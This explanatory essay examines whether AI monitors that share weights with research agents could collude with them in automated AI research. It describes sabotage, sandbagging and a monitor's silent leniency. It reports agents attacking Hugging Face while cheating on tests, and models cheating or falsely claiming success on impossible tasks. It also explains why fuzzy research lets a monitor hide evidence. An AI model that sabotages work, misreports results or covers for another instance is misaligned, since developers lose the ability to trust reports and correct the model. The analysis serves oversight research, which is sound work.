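# Why automated AI research could give colluding AI instances many places to hide

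## Research agents, their AI monitors and what collusion would mean

Automated AI research is the use of AI models to build and study AI models. It includes designing experiments, writing code, training and testing models, and reporting the results. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now give a large share of this work to *research agents*, AI models that take experiments from planning to write-up over many steps with little human help. Agents produce more than people can read, so developers also use *monitors*, AI models that read the records of other models' work and report anything suspicious.

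The research agent and its monitor may be the same model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, learned in training, and a developer can run many copies of it at once. Each running copy is an *instance*. Two instances have the same weights, and therefore the same knowledge and habits, but they do not share a conversation, so one can see what the other has done only if someone shows it. When one instance does the research and another checks it, the developer is more or less relying on a model to report on itself. If the first instance had a reason to want the work to go wrong, the second might have the same reason.

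### One study from question to write-up

The research group Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks that make up AI research and development, in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) uses these categories to sort the work of OpenAI's own agents. An ordinary study, such as one testing whether a certain change to training makes a model more honest, involves all six.

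A person usually decides to do the study, so the agent's record opens with an instruction, a few files, and the agent's reasoning about what the person wants. When the agent designs the study, it has to define the question precisely. "Honest" could mean that the model doesn't assert what it has reason to think false, that it admits when it doesn't know, or that it owns up to a mistake when someone asks. A change to training might improve one of these and worsen another. The agent chooses a definition, the test questions, an unchanged model for comparison, and the number of times to repeat the training. The record of this stage consists of a plan and, in the agent's reasoning, some of the options it passed over.

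To build the experiment, the agent writes scripts that prepare the data, train both models and score their answers, leaving abandoned drafts and error messages along the way. Running the experiment produces commands and logs, which can contain hours of training numbers, including those from runs that crashed and runs that the agent restarted with other settings. During analysis, the agent computes scores, drops answers that its scoring script couldn't read, and may look into a result that seems off. Finally, it writes a report of a page or two, with a headline such as "honesty rose by four points."

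The reasoning, commands, code, outputs and results of one agent's run together make up the agent's *trajectory*. The write-up is a very small part of it, and the part a busy person is most likely to read.

Much of the study concerned *defensible choices*, meaning choices among options that a competent researcher could justify about equally well. Examples are whether to use 200 test questions or 500, and whether to count an answer like "I'm not certain, but probably yes" as honest or as a dodge. *Entropy* measures, in bits, how unpredictable a choice is to someone who knows how such choices are usually made. If researchers take each option with some probability p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options. Two options that researchers favor equally give one bit, and eight give three. If 99 researchers in 100 would do the same thing, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, and the one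 who does otherwise stands out. Entropy does not measure how much a choice affects the result. For example, the order in which an agent lists its test questions may be very hard to predict and make no difference to the result.

The honesty study is also a *fuzzy task*, meaning that it has no clear test of success and experts may disagree about the result. A *crisp task* does have a clear test. For example, every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, the average speedup went from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most evaluations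 of agents as researchers have kept to narrow tasks like this, where success is easy to verify. A single project can include both kinds of task. Even the honesty study has crisp parts, such as getting the training script to run.

### How far the automation has gone

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," by which it means a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

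*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave a second set of figures in November. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents managed 79 percent of tasks that involved watching over a training run, but 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would account for part of the rise. It also reports that the researchers in charge of the first and largest stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September, credited every central idea to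 people. For its successor in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. That April, the company published a project, run nearly from end to end by agents, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

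METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. METR attributed the speedup mainly to AI assisting people, and less to AI working alone. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR on much of this.

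The most skeptical recent assessment comes from Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) judged in October that AI was "far from automating AI R&D," after agents that had to invent a training method achieved at most 15 percent of the gain from a recent human-designed method. This is compatible with the laboratories' figures, because agents can be very useful on well-specified tasks and still do poorly when they have to carry a project from idea to result. The worry about collusion arises even without full automation, as soon as agents do enough of the work that people stop reading it and ask another model about it instead.

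### Why the checker may be a copy

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. By October, Infobae reports, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, eleven times the May figure, and two thirds of them had four or more agents running at once at peak times. Nobody reads everything these agents produce. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer already checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before they go in. In a test on Anthropic's own history, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes a more general shift in which developers increasingly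 have AI write the tests and check the code too.

At Anthropic, Claude reviews what Claude writes, though the two may be different versions. Developers also have reasons to use the same model for both roles. A monitor has to understand the work, and a model much weaker than the agent may not. It might fail to see why a setting is odd, or raise an alarm at every technique it doesn't recognize. The model best able to understand the work is often the developer's strongest, which is also the one the developer would most like to use for the research.

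Weaker monitors are still useful, though. Researchers at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a weak monitor of a strong agent does better when it gets more computing time. It also does better when it can read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and extra computing time then helps more. A developer can also run several monitors, including older models, over one trajectory. So although developers are likely to choose an instance of the agent's own model as the monitor, especially for difficult work, they have other options.

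In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI invited a three-person team from METR to find out what had happened. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They considered the agents unreliable at this kind of work but, as Mother Jones reported in August, judged that a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, had no strong reason to think the model would try to sabotage the inquiry, but he doubted that the same would hold in future. The team noticed no lying in the model's analysis, but added that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred."

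An *untrusted model* is, roughly, one whose developer cannot rule out that it is working against them. The term depends on what the developer knows, so even a well-behaved model stays untrusted until someone can show that it behaves well. If the agent is untrusted, so is any monitor with the same weights.

Suppose the agent in the honesty study did work against its developer and didn't want the change to training adopted. It might commit *sabotage*, which means deliberately making work fail or mislead while appearing to do it properly. For example, it might train the changed model less carefully than the unchanged one, then report truthfully that the change didn't help. Or it might resort to *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below its ability. For example, it might be able to find the bug that spoiled the comparison but stop looking and call the result inconclusive. The two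 overlap, since an agent can make work fail by secretly holding back effort. To find out whether a monitor catches such behavior, a developer needs *labels*, which are reliable verdicts on whether a given piece of work is sabotage. The developer can then score the monitor's reports against them.

### What counts as collusion

*Collusion* means that an agent and its monitor, or several agents, act together against the developer's intentions, with or without exchanging messages. People often confuse three situations in which bad work by one copy of a model gets past another copy, and one of them isn't collusion.

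In the familiar kind of collusion, explicit agreement, the parties communicate, settle on a plan and carry it out. About 1,200 agents did this in the Hugging Face affair, handing work to one another and in some cases giving up their own success for the group's. Mother Jones quotes a line from one agent's reasoning: "We should obey collective." The case is good evidence that instances can cooperate against a developer's wishes, but much weaker evidence that a monitor would join in, because the agents tried to trick the automated system that graded them.

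Silent leniency requires no messages. The monitor reads the honesty study, sees that the agent deliberately trained the changed model carelessly, and reports nothing. The agent never asked for leniency, though it may have expected it because the monitor has the same weights, or it may have been lucky. Either way, the two have acted together against the developer, because the monitor withheld the evidence.

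When an agent and its monitor share a blind spot, the monitor has nothing to withhold. Suppose the scoring script counts vague answers as honest, so a model that has only learned to hedge appears more truthful. The agent doesn't notice the error, and neither does the monitor, which learned the same things from the same training. The developer gets a wrong result and a clean report, as with silent leniency, but neither AI has worked against the developer.

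A developer can't tell from the report alone whether the monitor was lenient or has a blind spot. It might help to give the monitor the same flaw in work it has no reason to favor. If it flags the flaw there but passes it in a copy's work, ignorance probably isn't the reason. If it misses the flaw in both places, a blind spot is more likely, and switching to a monitor from a different model family, with different gaps in its knowledge, might be enough to fix the problem.

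Whether instances of one model would cover for each other is an open question. The claim is that if they did, research would give them more room to do it than short coding problems do, for three reasons. Research records are long, so the evidence of sabotage may be a few lines in a trajectory that no person will read in full. Research also allows many defensible choices, so an agent can tilt a result by choosing options that any competent colleague might have picked. Finally, sabotage can look like ordinary weak research, so even when a study is visibly bad, a monitor can attribute it to poor work, and the developer may have no label to prove it was sabotage.

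## How research tasks differ from the short coding problems of early studies

The first studies of monitoring untrusted models, from 2023 onward, used short coding problems. The experimenters knew which solutions were harmful because they had arranged for them to be. How well these results apply to research depends on how much research differs from such problems.

### Problems with an eighteen-line answer

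HumanEval and APPS, two well-known collections of short coding problems from 2021, were designed to measure how well AI models could program, not to study oversight.

HumanEval is the smaller and simpler collection. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote its 164 problems by hand because their models had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. A computer then runs the function on several inputs and checks the outputs. Each problem has an average of 7.7 such tests, and an answer must pass all of them to count as correct.

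*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2021) introduced APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practice and compete. The easiest involve tasks like counting the vowels in a string, and the hardest come from advanced high-school and college competitions. The average problem statement is 293 words long, and the average human solution has 18 lines. Half the problems are for training models and half for testing them. Problems in the test half have an average of 21.2 tests each, and a solution must pass all of a problem's tests to count under the measure called strict accuracy. The collection also includes 232,421 solutions written by people, about 23 per problem.

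So even a short problem has many acceptable answers. Researchers used to grade a generated program with BLEU, a score for how closely its text matched a reference solution. Both teams found this misleading. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. On APPS, the scores rose as the problems got harder, although the models solved fewer of them. Running the program works better because all acceptable answers have to produce the same outputs, however different they look.

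In 2021, Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's current coding agent, solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval problems on the first try. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on APPS reached about 1 percent strict accuracy. A survey, *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), lists later APPS results of up to about 70 percent for methods built on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. By METR's estimates, which Lee (2026) discusses in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a programmer about 4 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could complete tasks of about 12 hours. Eighteen-line problems are no longer much of a test for the strongest models, and the two collections are now mainly of historical interest.

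### Research that runs for hours or days

The tasks in *ResearchGym* are closer to what a research agent does at an AI company. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) chose five papers from 1,387 that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. From each paper's code they kept the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods that the paper had tried to improve on, but removed the paper's own method. The agent has to think of a new method, build it and try to beat the older ones. It gets 12 to 24 hours, a single graphics processor and a budget of $10 to $20. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to a different dataset or setting, and the original papers' scripts compute the scores.

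In ResearchGym, an agent running on GPT-5 beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the method from the published paper. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The runs are more useful for showing how large the record gets. ResearchGym logs the agent's commands, its code edits and everything the system prints in response, and the agent also saves versions of its files as it goes. One recurring cause of failure was the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. A monitor running on the same model would face the same limit if it tried to read a whole run in one pass.

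Other research benchmarks vary widely in run time and cost. Garikaparthi and colleagues list one with 30-minute runs that cost about a dollar. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, allows 8 to 32 hours at about $123 a run, and PaperBench, in which agents reproduce published papers, allows 12 hours at about $466.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes still larger runs. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. No script could grade the answer, so the paper's original authors did, and they rejected both of the agents' papers. ResearchGym falls somewhere between these runs and the short coding problems, because its runs are long and the agent can choose its own method, but the task still has a clear test of success.

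### How long a task agents can complete

The larger the task an agent can finish alone, the more work a developer may receive without having seen any of the steps. The best-known measure of this task size is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a 50 percent chance of success. To calculate it, METR has skilled professionals do most of the tasks and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

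*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Since then, METR has struggled to find tasks that are long enough. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. This is why the 12-hour estimate is so uncertain. Lee points out that its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

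The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if METR's timings were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure." According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered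 none of them useful.

A time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works or how much it writes. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several rounds. A 12-hour task might therefore take an agent two or three hours and leave a fairly short record. But METR also requires that a task not split easily into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. Research is usually like this too, so a person who reads only part of the record may not understand it.

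METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR acknowledging that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments." Time horizons also vary with the type of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

Results from inside AI companies suggest that benchmarks and real work differ greatly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated in November that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The task lengths estimated from METR's data were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of this gap arises because METR times professionals who lack background knowledge of the task, and someone who knows the project might finish up to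 ten times faster. Even if that accounts for a factor of ten, the task length agents can handle in real work is still three to four times shorter than the benchmark would suggest. The task length at which agents succeed half the time was probably much longer, around two hours, since they completed nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

### One task of each kind

One HumanEval problem is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd ones in even positions, counting from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the right answer is 12, because positions zero and two hold 5 and 7. The solution is one line of Python. In 2021, Codex had a 17 percent chance of getting it right on any one try.

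If a programmer counts positions from one by mistake, the function returns 1 instead of 12, and the first test catches it. A mistake that affects only very long lists might get past all the tests, but a reader would have just one line to check.

The programmer could write a loop instead of one line, and choose almost any names and layout, without affecting the sum. In longer problems, some choices do matter. For example, two correct programs can differ enormously in speed. Short coding problems therefore differ from research partly in degree.

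One research task in ResearchGym is about *tokenization*, the step that cuts text into the fragments that a language model reads. A general-purpose method may cut the name of a chemical compound into meaningless pieces. The agent has 12 hours and $10 to find a better way to handle texts about materials science. There are 12 sub-tasks, such as picking out the names of materials in a text or working out how two of them are related. That leaves about an hour for each, including the time to come up with the idea.

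The scoring script uses F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall (R), the share of the right answers that the model finds. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If a model labels 100 phrases as materials, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 40, then P is 0.80, R is 0.67 and F1 is about 0.73. When there are several categories, a researcher can pool all the answers, which gives common categories more weight, or average the F1 scores for each category, which gives rare categories equal weight. The two methods can rank the same pair of models differently. In ResearchGym the paper's scripts specify which method to use, but in an open-ended study the agent might have to choose.

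The agent makes many other choices itself, such as how to split up chemical names, what text to learn the fragments from, how long to train, and when to give up on an idea. If its score ends up slightly below those of the older methods, the idea may have been bad, or the agent may have trained it for too short a time or spent too many of its 12 hours on the first few sub-tasks. None of this would be unusual, since the GPT-5 agent finished only 26.5 percent of the sub-tasks on average. A fault could be one wrong line in a script, as in the short problem, or it could be spread over a dozen choices that all look reasonable on their own.

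| | Short coding problem | Research task with a scoring script | Open-ended research question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of record | About 18 lines of code, plus any reasoning | Commands, code and outputs from 12 to 24 hours of work | The same, from up to six days of work |
| Test of success | Usually 8 to 21 automatic tests | A script that computes a score | The judgment of experts, who may disagree |
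| Acceptable answers | Many programs that all give the same outputs | Many methods, with different scores | Many methods, and often more than one conclusion |
| Where harm sits | Usually in a few lines | In one place or across many choices | In one place or across many choices, including how the agent frames the question |
| Labels | Yes, if experimenters planted the harm | Yes for planted harm, and often for cheating that breaks a clear rule | Few, unless experimenters planted the harm |
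| Cost of repeating the work | Almost nothing | $10 to $20 in ResearchGym, hundreds of dollars in some larger benchmarks | Thousands of dollars and several days |

### What carries over to research

The weaknesses of automatic tests should carry over to research tasks. Some APPS problems have only two or three tests, so Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the solutions to these problems that a model called GPT-Neo had written and that had passed. Of the 12 solutions that passed two tests, 8 were wrong. Of the 6 that passed three, 1 was wrong. The team considered this a minor problem, because the 8 false passes made up less than 1 percent of the two-test problems that the model couldn't really solve. That is reasonable for scoring the model. But it matters more to a developer who wants to use a particular solution that two thirds of the two-test passes were false, although the sample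 was small and GPT-Neo was a weak model. A research script that reduces an experiment to one score can likewise give flawed work a good score.

Judging work by its appearance is probably risky in research too. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of a program that seemed plausible at first glance but failed every test. Anyone who doubts a solution to a short problem can run the tests, but someone who doubts a plausible write-up of an open-ended study would have to redo some of the work.

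Trying many times and keeping the best attempt works well for short problems. When Chen and colleagues let a version of Codex try each problem 100 times, it solved 70.2 percent of them at least once. A correct program will normally pass its tests every time, but an experiment's results can vary between runs because training involves chance. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR study in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checks showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, of about 1 and 1.5 percent. Even if every agent is honest, the best of many research attempts may look best only because of chance.

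The number of repetitions also limits what a study can show about agents and monitors. Chen and colleagues generated 200 answers for each of 164 problems, and in the resulting 32,800 programs even a rare kind of failure appears often enough to count. The main ResearchGym experiment had 15 runs. If those runs were independent and equally difficult, one success in 15 would be compatible with a true success rate from 0.2 to 32 percent. A study of how often a monitor catches sabotage in research would be about as imprecise with 15 cases, and it would also need honest runs to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms.

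A monitor's failures on short problems should usually carry over to research. If it overlooks a harmful line among only 18 lines, it will probably overlook a similar one in hours of logs. There may be exceptions, because a research record contains drafts, error messages and test runs that could reveal what a finished program conceals. Success on short problems is weaker evidence of how a monitor will do on research. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Monitors might have similar trouble when they have to judge whether a study is sound instead of whether a program works.

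Reliable labels are the hardest part of the early studies to reproduce in research tasks. Experimenters can plant harm in research, as they did in short programs. Garikaparthi and colleagues built an AI inspector that checks finished runs for signs of cheating, such as changes to the scoring script or results the agent typed in by hand, and tested it on cheating they had planted. METR uses software and manual checks to flag suspicious runs on its own tasks, and several people then review each flagged run. Both methods work for cheating that breaks a clear rule, but careless training doesn't break one, so reviewers would still have to work out whether it was deliberate.

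## The case that research gives colluding instances room

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that honest mistakes in safety research done by AI agents could lead a developer to conclude that a dangerous model is safe (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026). This could happen even if the agents mean no harm and the developer reviews their results carefully. The paper is about alignment research, which aims to make AI models behave as people intend. If honest errors can get through review, deliberate ones might too, and a monitor that wanted to overlook them would have a ready excuse.

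### Why reviewers might miss honest errors

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, many instances of a developer's current model work with human researchers to study the next model. They produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is high enough, the developer puts the new model to work, and it helps assess its own successor. A mistake in one assessment can therefore affect all the later ones.

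Alignment research contains more fuzzy tasks than research on making models more capable. Researchers training a model to write better code can check their progress with a benchmark. But they can't put a model in a position to do serious harm just to test whether it would betray its developer. They have to measure proxies, such as the model's answers on honesty tests, the behavior of weaker and safer models, or signals from inside the network. Someone then has to judge what a good result on the proxy implies about how the model would behave when the stakes are real. Even the tests, which may look crisp, involve many small choices like those in the honesty study.

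People can check some fuzzy tasks reliably. They recognize pictures of buses, for example, even though it is difficult to write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Their example is nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed without good evidence that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Alignment researchers may not get as many chances to correct themselves, because a developer that trusts an overoptimistic assessment could release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

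People make errors in fuzzy research too, but the paper gives five reasons why agents' errors may be harder to find. First, developers train models partly on human approval, which removes only the errors people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py," and the model under test might see the name and realize it is being tested.

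Agents with the same weights and training are likely to make some of the same errors, so ten studies that agree may be much weaker evidence than they seem. Agents also produce research quickly, which pressures reviewers to hurry. The more studies an assessment draws on, the harder it is to see which ones share an assumption. Research on models far more capable than people may also rely on arguments that people can't follow.

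The last reason is the most speculative, since it concerns systems that don't exist yet. The first reason has some evidence behind it. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. So models do present bad work as good work. But the developers knew the tasks were impossible, so they knew any claim of success was false. A reviewer of a fuzzy study can't check claims that way. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in agents' research than in people's, and they concede that many of the agents' errors are still fairly easy to catch.

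How much this matters depends on who makes the important judgments, such as what to study and whether the evidence is good enough. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make most of them early in automation. Later, agents would invent the measures of success and write more and more of the safety assessments, while people acted somewhat like a funding body evaluating the results of a grant. A flaw in a measure an agent invented would then affect every study that used it. A developer could ask an agent to pick the few most important studies for people to read, but those people would then be relying on the agent's judgment of what is important.

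### From honest errors to deliberate ones

Bowkis and colleagues mention deliberate sabotage as one way the plan could fail, but they assume it doesn't happen, to show that the plan could fail anyway. Their paper is therefore not evidence that agents would sabotage research or that monitors would let them. The case for worrying about collusion adds the inference that if honest errors survive review, deliberate errors of the same kind could too.

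It is hard to dispute that research gives colluding instances room to hide if the reviewer sees only the finished study. Suppose an agent tests a model's honesty with questions that are too easy, without realizing it, and the reviewer doesn't notice. If another agent chooses the same questions because they are too easy and writes the same report, the reviewer is just as likely to miss the flaw, because the reports are identical.

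The step is weaker if the reviewer can see how the agent reached its result. The second agent had to know that the questions were too easy and decide to use them anyway, and it may have written this in its chain of thought. Jordan Taylor, another researcher at the AI Security Institute, wrote in a personal note in May 2026 that when AIs deliberately do bad things, people can usually catch them, either by monitoring their reasoning or because they admit it. Faults that a model doesn't know it has are usually much harder to catch. If this is right, deliberate errors are for now easier to find than honest ones, so we would overestimate how easy sabotage is if we judged by the honest errors that survive review.

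This is limited evidence, because Taylor was giving an overall impression and nobody can count the sabotage that went unnoticed. The examples include sabotage that researchers had asked for and bad behavior in tests designed to tempt a model, both of which may be easier to spot than sabotage in ordinary work. Taylor also made a possible exception for "slop," work that looks passable but has little value, and sabotaged research might look a lot like that. Taylor thought that overseers might be "playing on easy-mode today," because future models will be better at evading oversight and will do work that people find harder to understand.

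Honest mistakes aren't aimed at a particular result, so across a set of studies they may partly cancel out, unless they have a common cause. A saboteur's errors would all favor the same conclusion, so fewer of them could change a safety assessment. But a saboteur has to find a flaw that matters and that the reviewer will miss, and it could be wrong about either. Someone who compared many studies might also notice that the errors all favored one side. Taylor lists searching for such diffuse patterns as a neglected area of oversight.

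The five reasons don't all apply equally well to sabotage. Both deliberate and accidental errors are harder to find when there is a lot of research to check or when people can't follow its arguments. The point about strange mistakes is less relevant, because it concerns accidents. Shared weights matter more for sabotage. They lead even honest agents to make the same mistakes, and they might also give untrusted agents the same aims.

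Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would partly test the added step. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would use other agents to help find them. The researchers would record which errors got through, how serious they were, and how well different review methods worked. If the collection also contained known honest errors, the researchers could compare how often the second team missed honest and deliberate ones. But an agent that hides errors because someone told it to may behave differently from one that has its own reasons.

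Harm can come from a single incriminating act, such as stealing a model's weights, or from many innocent-looking acts that do damage only together. The case for worrying about research relies mostly on the second kind, because a monitor that reviews twenty slightly unfortunate choices may find no proof of wrongdoing.

### Why so much depends on the monitor

If people can't find the errors themselves, they need monitors that will report them. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) covers an analysis of how AI labs monitor their coding agents. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI based the analysis on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made public. OpenAI has a frontier model read about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about half an hour. Anthropic has several layers of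 monitoring, and in the last one people read roughly thirty summaries a week.

Even when an agent has no bad intentions, people who review its code may not judge it independently, because they tend to accept the agent's explanation of what it did and why. Over time, agents also write many of the tests and documents that reviewers use to decide what looks normal. According to Help Net Security, any consistent blind spot can end up in the tests that should catch it.

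*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a similar point about AI companies in general. DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, relied on people overseeing AI systems at least as well as they oversee human employees. The review considers this unlikely because companies have economic reasons to relax oversight and can't easily expand human review as fast as AI output grows. It also warns that if AI systems help write the monitors and logging software that later oversee AI systems, an AI trying to escape oversight could use that work to undermine it.

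Developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). They then rely on the second agent to report what it finds about the first. Economists have studied the same problem among people since the 1980s.

### A supervisor with a reason to keep quiet

The economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) describes an organization with three levels. The *principal* wants some work done, the *agent* does it, and the *supervisor* watches the agent and reports to the principal, who can't watch the agent directly. One of Tirole's examples is a manager, a foreman and a worker. Another is the economics profession, a PhD adviser and a PhD student. In AI research, the developer is the principal, the monitor is the supervisor, and the research agent is the agent.

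Suppose a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal can see that the parts have arrived but can't tell in time whether they are any good. An engineer checks a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the principal pays the engineer a fixed wage and can see all payments between the three of them, the engineer has no reason to lie. The principal then knows as much as the engineer and can pay the worker less when more parts are faulty.

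Now suppose the worker can secretly pay the engineer. Each faulty part in the report costs the worker money, so both gain if the engineer leaves some out and the worker shares the savings. Tirole shows that in this example the reports become worthless, so the principal might as well not hire an engineer. For this to happen, it is enough that bribes are possible and the principal can't see them.

The engineer in this version can forge evidence, whereas the supervisor in the version published in a journal in 1986 can only hide it. That supervisor sometimes finds proof of how productive the agent is and sometimes finds nothing. The only possible lie is to claim there was nothing to find, and the principal can't tell whether the claim is true because sometimes it is.

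A simple calculation shows why silence is safer when nobody can later prove that there was something to report. Let b be what the supervisor gains by keeping quiet, and R the reward for reporting. Let q be the chance that someone later proves that the supervisor hid something, and F the penalty if they do. A supervisor who cares only about the average payoff will keep quiet if

b > R + qF.

Suppose b is 10, the penalty F is 100 and there is no reward for reporting. If the chance of proof is 20 percent, the expected penalty is 20, so the supervisor does better to report. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected penalty is 5, so the supervisor does better to keep quiet. If there is no chance of proof, the size of the penalty makes no difference, and the principal can get an honest report only by offering a reward larger than b. A dishonest supervisor takes more risk by reporting than by staying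 silent, because a report gives the principal a specific claim to check.

In research, q depends on the kind of flaw. If an agent changes the scoring script to raise its own score and the monitor says nothing, someone can open the file later and find the change. If the agent chooses test questions that slightly favor one result, the monitor can say that the questions seemed reasonable, which may be true. Later experiments might show that the study was wrong, but not whether the monitor noticed the bias and kept quiet or missed it just as the agent did.

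Rewards for reporting work in the 1986 model because the supervisor can't invent proof. But a monitor that reads research often has only a suspicion, and a developer that rewards every suspicion will get many false ones.

Economists have found ways to make use of suspicions, though. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort study a supervisor with "soft" information, which roughly means the supervisor can't prove it to anyone else. If the supervisor doesn't mind risk, the principal can hand over the organization's profit and let the supervisor bear the cost of bad work. If the supervisor does mind risk, the principal has to balance the supervisor's incentive to be honest against providing some insurance against that risk. Tirole also points out that a supervisor can still be useful if the principal ties the supervisor's pay to a result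 that the principal can see and that is related to the true quality of the work.

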